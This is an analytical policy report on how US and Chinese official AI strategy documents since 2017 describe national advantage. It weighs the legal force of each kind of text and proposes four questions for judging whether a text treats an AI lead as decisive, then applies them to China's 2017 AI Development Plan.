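# Dominance language in official US and Chinese AI strategy documents since 2017

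## The documents and what each kind of text can commit a government to

Since 2017 the US and Chinese governments have published many plans, orders and memoranda on artificial intelligence (AI), and most include some claim about national rank. American officials have written of leadership, of winning a race and, since January 2025, of dominance. Chinese officials write of reaching world-leading levels and of occupying what translators usually call the "commanding heights". The two states are also rivals in trade, diplomacy and military power, so it matters how much advantage each thinks a lead in AI would bring.

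In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, wrote that the country had to develop AI "to create new competitive advantage", as translated by four specialists on Chinese technology policy in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). In June 2026 President Donald Trump undertook, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage". Both governments want an advantage, but a decisive one, in the ordinary sense of the word, settles the matter, while a competitor with a lesser advantage may still lose. The question is whether each government officially believes that a lead in AI would settle the wider contest between them, or that it is one competitive advantage among many.

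The word "official" covers several kinds of text. The same sentence can appear in a speech, a commission's report or an order signed by a president, and it binds different people in each case, though one of the three binds nobody. Before judging the phrases, it helps to know who writes these texts and who has to obey them.

In this report, an AI lead means being ahead of rivals on some stated measure of AI, without implying how much that is worth. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Export controls here are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026 lets the National Security Agency determine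 when a system counts as a "covered frontier model", which its developer may then voluntarily submit for government review before release.

### Chinese texts

The State Council completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan) on July 8, 2017, and released it as a notice on July 20. Notices, like the State Council's "opinions" and "decisions", fall outside China's Law on Legislation and do not have the force of law, so a Chinese company that ignored the 2017 Plan would not have broken any statute.

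The State Council's 2017 AI plan was followed by a great deal of money. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) explains why, treating the document as more a "wish list" than a plan. In English, the section of headline goals runs to about 530 words and the section of tasks to 6,704. The tasks section lists hundreds of technologies that the central government would like others to build, including smart fisheries and parcel sorting, with few instructions on how. Mayors and provincial governors who want a promotion can learn from the list what the State Council favors. These officials control subsidies, public contracts and demonstration projects, and they began to use them. One economic development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) into a venture capital fund for AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also published its own three-year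 action plan in December 2017.

MacroPolo contrasts this with China's high-speed railways, which central officials designed and state-owned firms largely built, at a cost of around $360 billion in a decade. AI policy worked differently because private companies did most of the technical work, though Beijing gave much more direct orders in some areas, especially chips and military projects. The link between AI projects and promotion is an inference, because the Party does not publish its criteria for promoting officials and outsiders cannot check how much credit a mayor got for an AI project. Still, the account explains how a text with no legal force could produce so much activity. Ministries and provinces read it as a signal of what their superiors want and work out the details themselves.

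The State Council used the same method again in August 2025, with its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, a policy for spreading AI through the economy. The text in CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) opens by addressing the governments of all provinces, autonomous regions and province-level cities, and all ministries and commissions. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan considers the document less important than the 2017 Plan but expects it to lead to a similar series of follow-up documents. An "AI+Energy" policy had already appeared when Sheehan wrote.

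A speech at a Politburo study session has even less legal standing but possibly more political weight. The Politburo is the small body at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. Its study sessions are regular two-hour meetings on subjects that General Secretary Xi Jinping considers priorities, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. An outside expert gives a briefing and Xi makes concluding remarks. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the briefing at the session on AI on April 25, 2025. It was the first on that subject since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

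Paul Triolo, a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, describes these occasions as a chance for Xi to tell both an industry and the bureaucracy what he prefers. Xi rarely makes direct statements about AI, so analysts study each one closely. However, they are working from a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, and the remarks in it set no deadlines or budget. Officials can learn Xi's general direction from the remarks, but must wait for another document to learn what to do.

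The five-year plan for the whole economy outranks all of these. The Party's Central Committee issues recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan, and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approves it. The full text is called an "outline", but it is the authoritative version, according to CSET's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021). For seventy years this procedure rested on a mixture of written rules and custom. Then, on March 12, 2026, the legislature approved the 15th plan, which runs to 2030, along with the first statute on how the state makes and carries out such plans, according to NPC Observer's *Chinese Legislature Revokes Landmark 1985 Delegation of Economic Lawmaking Power* (2026).

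Wei (2026), in *Law on National Development Plans*, prints the statute beside its three drafts. Under article 4, the five-year plan sets out the state's strategic intentions and the government's priorities, and every other plan at every level must follow it. Articles 22 and 26 require provinces and ministries to draw up measures for carrying out the five-year plan and to make policies consistent with it. Central government money goes first to the plan's major tasks and projects. Changing a published plan requires the Party's agreement and a vote of the legislature's standing committee. Under article 34, results are to serve as "an important reference" in judging how well regions and ministries have done their jobs.

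That last phrase leaves open how much results will count. But the law puts in writing something that MacroPolo could only infer in 2018. China Policy's *how consequential is China's new Planning Law?* (2026) goes further and reads the law as a turn toward central command, with local experiments serving to refine Beijing's design. If that is right, the wish-list picture fits the 2017 Plan better than whatever follows from the 15th five-year plan. In either case the duties fall on officials, who have much less to carry out under a general ambition than under a numbered target or a named project.

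### American texts

Readers often meet American thinking on AI rivalry through the *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the Commission), which was never government policy. Congress created the Commission in section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. According to the report's preface, the Commission's task was to make recommendations to the President and Congress. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, who included business executives, academics and national security professionals. All of them agreed on the final text of March 2021.

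The commissioners could only advise, so they attached draft legislation and draft executive orders for others to enact or sign. Congress had already made a number of their earlier recommendations law by writing them into the defense act for fiscal year 2021. The rest of the report, including all its claims about the value of an AI lead, remained the opinion of 15 well-placed people. It is good evidence of what officials were hearing, but not of what the United States had decided.

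Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, explains that an executive order can have the force of law if the President draws on a power that the Constitution or a statute confers. Usually the budget office circulates a draft to the agencies concerned, Justice Department lawyers check that it is legal, and the President signs it. The order tells officials how to run their agencies, and it affects private companies mostly through what those officials then do. Courts can review an order, and later presidents can revoke it with a signature, as they often do. Trump revoked President Joe Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, when he returned to office in January 2025.

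A national security memorandum differs from an executive order mostly in name. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000 that the two do not differ in substance in their legal effect, in an opinion quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013). The name also changes between presidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) records that these documents were called "National Security Presidential Directives" under George W. Bush, "Presidential Policy Directives" under Barack Obama and "National Security Presidential Memoranda" under Trump. Biden's version was the "National Security Memorandum", so his October 2024 memorandum on AI is NSM-25 and Trump's of June 2026 is NSPM-11, although both are the same kind of instrument.

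Secrecy sets these memoranda apart. Many are classified in full, and both of the AI memoranda provide for a classified annex alongside the public text. Biden's, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had an annex that dealt with, among other things, countering adversaries' use of AI. Trump's called for one within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. An outsider can therefore establish what a president was willing to say in public about an AI lead, but not whether the annex contains a blunter or more cautious view.

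The public parts contain orders. In NSPM-11, for instance, Trump gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. As is usual for such memoranda, it depends on funding from Congress and gives nobody a right to sue.

A White House action plan carries more weight than the Commission's advice but less than a signed order. "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan) came out on July 23, 2025, as a product of Executive Order 14179, which Trump had signed that January. According to ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*, the White House science office, the President's AI adviser David Sacks and the National Security Advisor jointly led the work. The Action Plan therefore states the administration's policy, which the Commission's report never did. But its operative items are headed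 "Recommended Policy Actions", each usually with a lead agency, such as the Federal Communications Commission for a review of whether state AI laws interfere with that agency's work. The policy database that hosts AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) labels the document "enacted", which overstates its force, because a recommendation takes effect when the agency acts on it or the President turns it into an order.

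A document's rank matters, but some of its sentences are more binding than others. Trump's "decisive and enduring AI advantage" comes from section 1 of NSPM-11, the statement of purpose, which assigns no tasks. The State Council's "new competitive advantage" comes from the 2017 Plan's opening survey of the strategic situation, well before the targets. Both phrases are official, but neither is an instruction that officials have to carry out.

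### What is in force

The main texts of these kinds, with their status in December 2026:

| Date | Text | Issuer | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 20, 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan (the 2017 Plan) | State Council | Signal to ministries and provinces; not law | Current; last targets fall in 2030 |
| October 2018 | Politburo study session on AI | Xi Jinping, via Xinhua | Political signal | A second session on AI followed in 2025 |
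| March 2021 | Final report of the Commission | The Commission | Advice only | The Commission closed in October 2021 |
| March 2021 | 14th Five-Year Plan | National People's Congress | Guides all lower plans | Ended in 2025 |
| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | Binding on agencies | Not in force; Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| October 24, 2024 | NSM-25 | President Biden | Binding on agencies; classified annex | **Not in force**; NSPM-11 replaced it |
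| January 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | President Trump | Binding on agencies | In force |
| April 25, 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Xi Jinping, via Xinhua | Political signal | No expiry date |
| July 23, 2025 | The Action Plan | White House | Policy statement with recommendations to agencies | Current |
| August 26, 2025 | "AI+" opinions | State Council | Signal to ministries and provinces; not law | Current |
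| October 2025 | Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan | Party Central Committee | Basis for the State Council's draft | The finished plan followed in March 2026 |
| March 12, 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | National People's Congress | Guides all lower plans, now under statute | In force to 2030 |
| March 12, 2026 | Law on National Development Plans | National People's Congress | Statute | In force |
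| June 2, 2026 | Executive order on AI innovation and security | President Trump | Binding on agencies; voluntary for developers | In force |
| June 5, 2026 | NSPM-11 | President Trump | Binding on agencies; provides for a classified annex | In force |

NSM-25 is the document whose status readers are most likely to get wrong. Presidential directives survive a change of president until someone revokes them, so Biden's memorandum stayed in effect for more than sixteen months of Trump's second term. Trump then rescinded and replaced it, along with its accompanying guidance, in section 3(f) of NSPM-11. (Klare dates NSPM-11 to June 6, but the official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), gives June 5.) NSM-25 is still the best statement of the Biden administration's position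 in October 2024, but it no longer directs any American agency.

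## What it would mean for a lead in AI to be decisive

Readers have to judge how much officials think an AI lead is worth from what a document claims, because its legal force is a poor guide. A president can make a modest claim about AI in a binding order and an enormous one in a nonbinding speech.

### Four claims about AI and power

Officials make four claims about AI and national power, each stronger than the one before, and they often run them together:

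- AI is useful to national power.
- Leading in AI is an important advantage.
- AI underlies most other advantages.
- A lead in AI would settle the contest between states for good.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI is useful. A country ranked tenth in the world in AI could still use it to read satellite images or run a power grid. Rank matters only to the claim that leading in AI is an important advantage. Even if that is true, the leader might still lose ground because its workforce shrinks or it quarrels with its allies.

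The claim that AI underlies most other advantages is much bigger. If growth, science and weapons all depend on AI, a lead in it spreads to them as well, but the leader does not necessarily win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a future in which AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. Other states could then keep up militarily by developing and spreading AI themselves, so the leader would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. A state's advantage might even come from using AGI widely rather than from leading its development. An official who expects AI to transform everything may therefore still expect the rivalry to continue.

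### What people mean by "decisive"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most demanding definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a "decisive strategic advantage" is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could get that far ahead of everyone else. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of KatjaGrace's (2014) online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A large state starts with far more than a billion dollars, so it would need a smaller gain in productivity.

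What counts as a decisive lead also changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, says that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also suggests that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the winner might have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a lower threshold, an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Security documents often describe AI as dangerous, but a government can believe that without believing that anyone could use AI to dominate the world.

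Soldiers often use "decisive" for something far short of final victory. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines a "decisive point" as key terrain, an event or another factor that lets commanders gain "a marked advantage" or contributes materially to success. A commander can take several decisive points and still lose the war. *Decisiveness and Victory*, an essay from the Israeli think tank JISS, uses "decisiveness" for the military groundwork and "victory" for the political result that leaders build on it.

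Bartholomees (2008), in *Theory of Victory*, is stricter and calls a win decisive to the extent that it settles the political issues behind the war. Even a great battlefield victory may therefore not be decisive at all. Bartholomees recalls that after the Vietnam War, the American colonel Harry Summers told a North Vietnamese officer that the United States had won all the battles. The officer replied that this might be so but was irrelevant.

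Between two rival states, a lead in AI could sensibly be called decisive if it would settle their wider contest, last, and leave the loser no way to compensate for it. This standard requires more than winning a battle but less than dominating the world, because the winner need not rule anyone else.

### Four questions to ask of a text

That definition yields four questions:

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
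|---|---|---|
| How far does the lead reach? | Only to one sector or one kind of operation | To the whole contest, including military and economic power |
| Does the race have an end? | No, the competition continues indefinitely | Yes, at some point one side has won |
| Does the lead last? | Only until a rival catches up | Yes, rivals cannot catch up |
| Can other strengths offset it? | Yes, for example nuclear weapons, industry or allies | No |

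A lead is decisive only if all four answers are strong, because one weak answer leaves the rival a way to stay in the contest. The United States won the race to the Moon when its astronauts landed there in July 1969. It will always have been first, and no other Soviet strength could undo that. But the victory had little effect beyond rocketry and prestige, and the Cold War went on for two more decades.

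A lead in AI could be permanent without being decisive. If one country always stayed a year ahead of its rival in every use of AI, the rival would still have its own army and government. People who expect AI to be decisive therefore usually describe a point at which the contest ends. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sets out their reasoning. They argue that once AI systems do most AI research, even a small lead will feed on itself and grow faster and faster. The leader will then use its AI to develop weapons that can neutralize any opponent cheaply, which will end the contest. The paper calls this view the "dominance doctrine", a label for a school of experts and not for any government's policy. It contrasts with the "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over a great deal of human work without letting one state prevail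 over all the others.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb gave the United States the means to threaten other states' survival, but it ended with the Soviet test of August 1949. In a discussion that KatjaGrace hosted, participants disagreed about what the monopoly had been worth. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year, and was thankful that it did not. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941–1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Neither claim can be tested, but both participants assume that a temporary lead is worth only what its holder does with it before it ends. Judgments about the outcome of a war can also change. As Bartholomees notes, the First World War looked like an Allied victory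 in 1918 but now looks like a military success that left the underlying issues unresolved and made some of them worse.

Nuclear weapons are also the most obvious way to offset a lead in AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that even AI far beyond human ability would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if the gain came suddenly and undermined a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Rivals can match gradual improvements. And if a nuclear power could still retaliate, the AI's owner might expect to win an all-out war but not dare to start one, for fear of losing a major city. Gray (2002) similarly warns in *Defining and Achieving Decisive Victory* that technology is no cure-all, because belligerents play to their strengths and find substitutes for what they lack.

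Gray also reasonably advises against treating decisive victory as all or nothing. A document with three strong answers comes much closer to treating a lead as decisive than a document with none, and the questions let readers identify what is missing.

Most documents leave at least one of the questions open, and an unanswered question counts as neither yes nor no. A plan for factories need not discuss whether a lead lasts. A government that did think a lead decisive would also have a motive to keep quiet. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a rival that shared the belief might see the government's AI project as a threat to its existence and attack the data centers before the project succeeded. Officials may also exaggerate to win a budget. A text with two strong answers and two blanks is therefore inconclusive, but one clearly weak answer is enough to show that the text does not treat a lead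 as decisive. A government's conduct is separate evidence and may contradict what its documents say.

### Three wordings put to the test

On September 1, 2017, President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quotes this translation from the Russian broadcaster RT. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Putin brought AI to the forefront of international politics that month.

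Ruling the world is the furthest any lead could reach, and no other strength could offset it. Putin did not say what a country has to achieve to become the leader, or whether another could later take its place. The Associated Press (2017) paraphrased the remark as being about whoever "reaches a breakthrough", which adds a specific achievement that the words it went on to quote do not contain.

However, at the same event Putin also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and said that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how with the whole world. Other countries would soon catch up with a leader that did this. *Inside the Russian digital domain*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), treats the offer as not credible, but it also predicts that no single state will get ahead and then be able to stop competing.

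Putin's opening remarks in Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) were about national success in general. He told the students that competition is "always strong", and that some countries have larger populations than Russia and some have better technology and administration. He was describing a contest with no end in sight, in which several strengths count.

Putin returned to the subject on May 30, 2019, this time saying that someone with a monopoly in AI would rule the world, according to TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions* (2019). A monopoly is much more than a lead, since nobody else has the technology at all. Defense One (2019) blurred the difference by describing the remark as promising power to any government with "a big enough lead".

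Any industry ministry might write that AI will make the country's manufacturers more competitive. That sentence mentions one sector without denying that AI matters in others, so it gives almost no indication of how far the advantage would reach. It does not mention an end to the race, how long the benefit would last, what might offset it, or even rank. The official who wrote it may privately think that AI will decide everything, but a reader can conclude only that the ministry considers AI useful.

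"Achieve and maintain," which the Action Plan applies to technological dominance, is a harder case. The Department of Defense lists "maintain" among the verbs for which the standard dictionary meaning often applies. In ordinary English, people maintain things that would otherwise decay, such as a road or a lead in a race. The phrase therefore implies, though only weakly, that a country can lose its lead.

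In the most extreme scenario that Amadori and colleagues describe, however, the winner could "maintain an unassailable world order", and victory itself provides the means of doing so. The neighboring sentences usually show which meaning is intended. If the text calls for more chips, power plants and engineers so that rivals do not catch up, it is describing a lead that takes constant work. If it explains how the leader could stop others from competing at all, the lead may be decisive. If it does neither, the ordinary meaning should stand.

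### How much weight loose wording can bear

One possible objection to this sort of reading is that drafters pick strong words because they sound good, without checking them against Bostrom. Even the American military, which takes definitions seriously, has struggled with this vocabulary. *Defining Decisive* (Lawhorn, 2001), a monograph by an Army National Guard major, is devoted to the problem. Twenty years later, the Department of Defense dictionary still had no entry for "decisive" on its own or for "dominance", although it defined cyberspace superiority as a "degree of dominance". According to its introduction, the constraints on terms in military doctrine do not limit the terms in policy documents.

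The word "decisive" in a presidential memorandum is not enough to show that the president expects AI to settle the contest with China. But some wordings are still stronger than others. The same dictionary distinguishes air superiority, which lets a force operate at a given time and place without prohibitive interference, from air supremacy, where the enemy cannot interfere effectively anywhere in the operational area. Political terms also differ in strength, though no dictionary enforces the differences. For example, calling a country a monopolist in AI is a stronger claim than calling it a leader.

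Loose wording also weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. A speechwriter can easily add an adjective without much thought, but an explanation of how a lead would end the contest is hard to write by accident. Suppose a strategy document predicted that AI would soon do its own research, that the gap would then grow until no rival could close it, and that the leader could disarm everyone else. That document would give strong answers to all four questions, even without the word "decisive".

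## First-mover advantage: China's 2017 Plan

In the 2017 Plan, the State Council explains at some length why China needs to lead in AI. The Plan's opening lines promise to build China's "first-mover advantage" (先发优势), an ordinary business term for the benefit of entering a field before rivals have taken the best customers and staff. The phrase is odd because the Plan soon admits that China is behind.

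### The argument for AI

China's 2017 plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition". It says the main developed countries treat AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and security, and are rushing to issue plans for technology, talent and standards. It argues that China must "firmly seize the strategic initiative" because its own security situation has become more complex.

The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), uses a stronger term for what other countries want than for what China wants. It describes developed countries as seeking 主导权, the dominant or controlling position, and says China should hold 战略主动, the strategic initiative. DigiChina's English translation obscures this contrast by using "initiative" for both. A side with the initiative acts first and makes its opponent respond, but it can still lose.

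The Plan next turns to economic growth, which officials had begun to describe as slowing to a "new normal". It presents AI as a "new engine" that could transform production and consumption and bring a decade or more of prosperity.

The 2017 Plan's paragraph on society covers both services and control. It says AI will help schools, hospitals, pension offices and courts cope with an aging population. It also says AI will let officials "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and act on them, and it calls this role irreplaceable in keeping society stable.

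The plan then lists the risks of AI, which are disruption to jobs, legal and ethical problems, invasions of privacy and strain on the norms of international relations. The list does not include defeat by a rival with better AI. The plan calls for AI to remain "safe, reliable, and controllable", and a later section promises safety testing and tougher discipline for people who abuse data.

### Behind in 2017, ahead by 2030

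According to the 2017 Plan, China already ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition. It also had plenty of data and demand, but few major original results. It trailed the developed countries by a wide margin in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and much of the related equipment and software, and it had far too few leading researchers. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, told reporters the day after publication that Chinese companies most lacked top talent compared with foreign ones, according to a State Council Information Office transcript (2017).

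The State Council planned to close the gap in three steps:

| By | Position in AI | Role of AI in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the advanced countries overall | A new source of growth and a new way to improve people's lives |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | The main force behind industrial upgrading |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall; the world's primary AI innovation center | Wide use in production, daily life, government and defense |

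Only the last step requires a lead in all areas. In the government's English summary, the State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), that goal is only "a global innovation center". Each step also has targets for industry size and regulation. By 2025, for example, China should have its first AI laws and some capacity to assess and control AI safety.

The 2020 goal was less ambitious than it looked. In May 2016, officials had issued a three-year AI plan, under the notice *关于印发《“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案》的通知*, that aimed to bring China's overall AI technology and industry level with the rest of the world by 2018. The State Council in effect allowed two more years to reach much the same goal. It also wanted the industry's competitiveness to reach the international first tier by 2020, but this measure was so loose that officials could hardly fail to meet it.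 Li told reporters in July 2017 that China was already in the first tier.

### Who wrote it, and what prompted them

Li also traced the Plan to July 2016, when Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies proposed a major state research project on AI. The leadership quickly accepted the idea and decided to write a national plan as well. The science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the main economic planning agency) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering drafted it under Vice Premier Liu Yandong, with several hundred experts taking part. The Politburo's Standing Committee and the State Council then approved it. Xi had already issued several written instructions on AI, and the Plan's first sentence, about AI profoundly changing human society and the world, repeats one of them almost word for word. In the same instruction, Xi told officials to seize the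 first chance in the field, so the first-mover language probably came from the top leadership.

Much of the Plan's technical content resembles *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), a paper by Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at the Academy of Engineering. Pan recommended research in five areas that all became priorities in the Plan: big data, crowd intelligence, "cross-media" systems that combine text, sound and images, close cooperation between people and machines, and autonomous systems. He argued mainly from China's needs in cities, factories and medicine. According to Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), Pan went on to head the committee that advised the government on carrying out the Plan.

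Popular accounts of the Plan's origins begin with the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) and an article from the think tank CNAS (2017) both called this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Both relied on the same New York Times interviews with two professors who advised the Chinese government, so they amount to one piece of evidence. Chinese specialists writing at the time provide better support. The policy proposal *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016) opens with Lee's defeat, and Pan discusses it too. Ke lost only two months before the Plan was published, far too late to have prompted it. Lee's defeat came four months before the academicians made their proposal and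 may well have contributed to it, but the government had been working on AI policy since at least 2015, as part of a program to spread the internet through industry.

The Obama administration's reports on AI are less likely to have prompted the plan. They came out in October 2016, and if the Chinese leadership accepted the July proposal as quickly as Li said, it had already decided to write a plan by then. Li said that the drafters had studied foreign AI plans, without naming any, and that the main lesson they took was how much foreign companies valued talent. The American reports may still have shaped the plan's paragraph on what developed countries were doing.

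### Where defense comes in

The 2017 Plan calls for integrating AI with national defense as well as with the economy and society, and its targets for 2025 and 2030 mention defense again. One of its six sections of tasks covers military-civil integration, the policy of sharing technology between the armed forces and civilian institutions. This section calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and equipment, and for civilian scientists to join defense projects.

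That section has roughly 265 Chinese characters, in a text of about 20,000. The sections on the "smart" economy and society are together more than ten times as long, and cover details such as software companions for the elderly.

Still, the section's length is a poor guide to military importance, because the State Council does not command China's armed forces and a public document was unlikely to contain their plans. Triolo and Goodrich report that three military organizations had seats in the office set up in September 2017 to carry out the Plan. They believe the army's main concern was to adopt private companies' inventions quickly. The short section shows that the drafters wanted this to happen, but it does not show how much the generals expected from it.

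### How much a lead would be worth

The largest claim in China's 2017 Plan is that AI will improve productivity, public services and defense at the same time, and so raise "comprehensive national power". This comes close to saying that AI underlies most other advantages.

The 2017 Plan sets no end point for the competition. Reaching world-leading levels in 2030 would lay "an important foundation" for becoming an economic power, so China would have more to do even if the plan succeeded completely. The plan also refers to a "new round" of competition in science and technology, which suggests there were earlier ones.

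The Plan also does not treat a lead as permanent. The United States was ahead in 2017, and the State Council proposed to catch up by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. Officials may have thought that a Chinese lead would be harder to reverse. The phrase "first-mover advantage" hints at this, as do the repeated calls to seize a "historic opportunity", which imply that the chance is temporary. However, the Plan never explains what would stop another country from overtaking China in the same way in the 2030s.

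The Plan also leaves open whether a country could make up for losing the competition in AI. The strengths it lists, such as data and a large market, would help China compete in AI but would not substitute for it. Because the Plan describes an open-ended contest in which others can overtake the leader, it falls well short of treating AI as decisive.

Officials' expectations of the technology support the same reading. The usual argument for a decisive lead depends on AI that can take over AI research. Li told reporters that experts generally expected AI close to human intelligence only around 2050, and Pan had written that machines were unlikely to surpass people's general intelligence in the next 60 years. The Plan does include mathematical models for 通用人工智能 in a box of research topics. The translators rendered the term as "common AI", but it is now the standard Chinese term for AGI. The models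 are part of one item among eight, with no suggestion that success would bring more than a scientific result.

The Plan includes language about seizing the initiative, but it also makes "Open-Source and Open" one of its four basic principles. It calls for the new state research project to share its basic theory and common technologies as open source, and it proposes a public pool of AI patents, joint international standards and research centers with other countries. These passages suggest that the government did not expect a lead alone to be decisive, since it would then have had little reason to share the theory.

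However, a country that is behind gains more from openness than it gives up. The same principle covers sharing between soldiers and civilians, and the Plan encourages Chinese companies to buy foreign ones and recruit the world's best scientists. Zhang (2017) reports in *Push for AI to strengthen global links* that Li invited Google and Amazon to open research centers in China and hoped they would help train specialists. So the cooperation was partly a way of catching up. Still, it suggests that the drafters expected ideas to keep spreading between countries, which would make any country's lead harder to keep.

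### A bid for primacy, or industrial policy as usual

Axios ran the headline "China declares AI war with U.S." A more serious case for reading the Plan as a bid for primacy rests on its 2030 target, which China's highest political body approved. The target promises that China will lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications. The Plan also set targets for growth, and a government that wanted only growth could have set those alone.

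The four translators published their own analyses alongside the text, in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017). One of them, Elsa Kania, pointed to the detailed agenda and the money behind it, thought China might overtake the United States, and expected the Chinese military to use the results in a new kind of "intelligentized" warfare. Even Triolo and Goodrich, who stressed how far behind China was, described the Plan in a table as a roadmap to "dominate" (their word) the AI sector by 2030.

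Rogier Creemers, another of the translators, saw the Plan as a product of central planning. Chinese planners start from what they regard as the main problem of the period and work down to smaller problems. At the time, they saw the main problem as the gap between people's material needs and the country's productivity, and AI was one more answer to the smaller problems. Some phrases in the Plan were there only to soothe officials in a bureaucracy that needs consensus. Creemers wrote that it would be an error to see the Plan merely as a ploy for world domination.

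The other two translators, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, noted that the Plan benefited China's science ministry, which had been losing influence and now had an AI program to run. They also doubted that one nation could lead in AI as a whole, because a Chinese company with unmatched language software for Chinese users might be unable to sell it in any other language.

The vocabulary supports Creemers, because Chinese officials wrote this way about any industry they wanted to promote. Eight months before the 2017 Plan, the State Council's *国务院关于印发“十三五”国家战略性新兴产业发展规划的通知* (2016) used several of the same expressions about emerging industries that included biotechnology, new energy and electric cars. It called these industries a "new engine" and a source of new competitive advantage, and said some of their companies had entered the first tier internationally.

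When a television reporter asked about the American position in AI, Li replied that the Plan was not meant to challenge any country. This reassurance is limited evidence of the Plan's aims, because Li would have had to give it in any case. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), a second vice-minister, Wang Zhigang, called the Plan a major step toward making China a global leader in science and technology.

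Industrial policy accounts for most of the text, though habit does not fully explain the promise to lead the world by a given year. The State Council probably did want first place. That does not mean it believed first place would settle the wider contest, and even Kania's reading does not explain how a Chinese lead would do that.

### The industry ministry's list of tasks

In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology turned part of the Plan into an action plan for 2018–2020. The action plan, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), sets four tasks: develop smart products; build up the sensors, chips and open-source software they rely on; bring AI into factories; and provide supporting services such as training data, testing and networks.

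Many of the tasks have numerical targets for 2020. Speech recognition in Chinese should be 96 percent accurate on average, and translation between Chinese and English more than 85 percent. Face recognition should identify people correctly more than 90 percent of the time in complex, moving scenes. Medical imaging systems should miss fewer than 1 percent of cases of certain common diseases. Digital workshops should cut their operating costs by 20 percent. The ministry also wanted smart televisions to take more than 90 percent of the market.

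The chip targets address a weakness the State Council had admitted. Chinese companies were to have a data center chip by 2020 that could perform 128 trillion calculations a second, and more than a trillion for each watt of power. In 2018 the Ministry of Education addressed the shortage of talent with a plan for universities, which CSET translated as *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*.

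The industry ministry's version puts less emphasis on international rivalry. The ministry hoped for "an international competitive advantage in several key areas" and wanted several products to reach an internationally advanced level, a much more modest goal than leading the world. The document assigns no task to the armed forces. Its tasks for the next three years involved products such as microphones, machine tools and hospital scanners.

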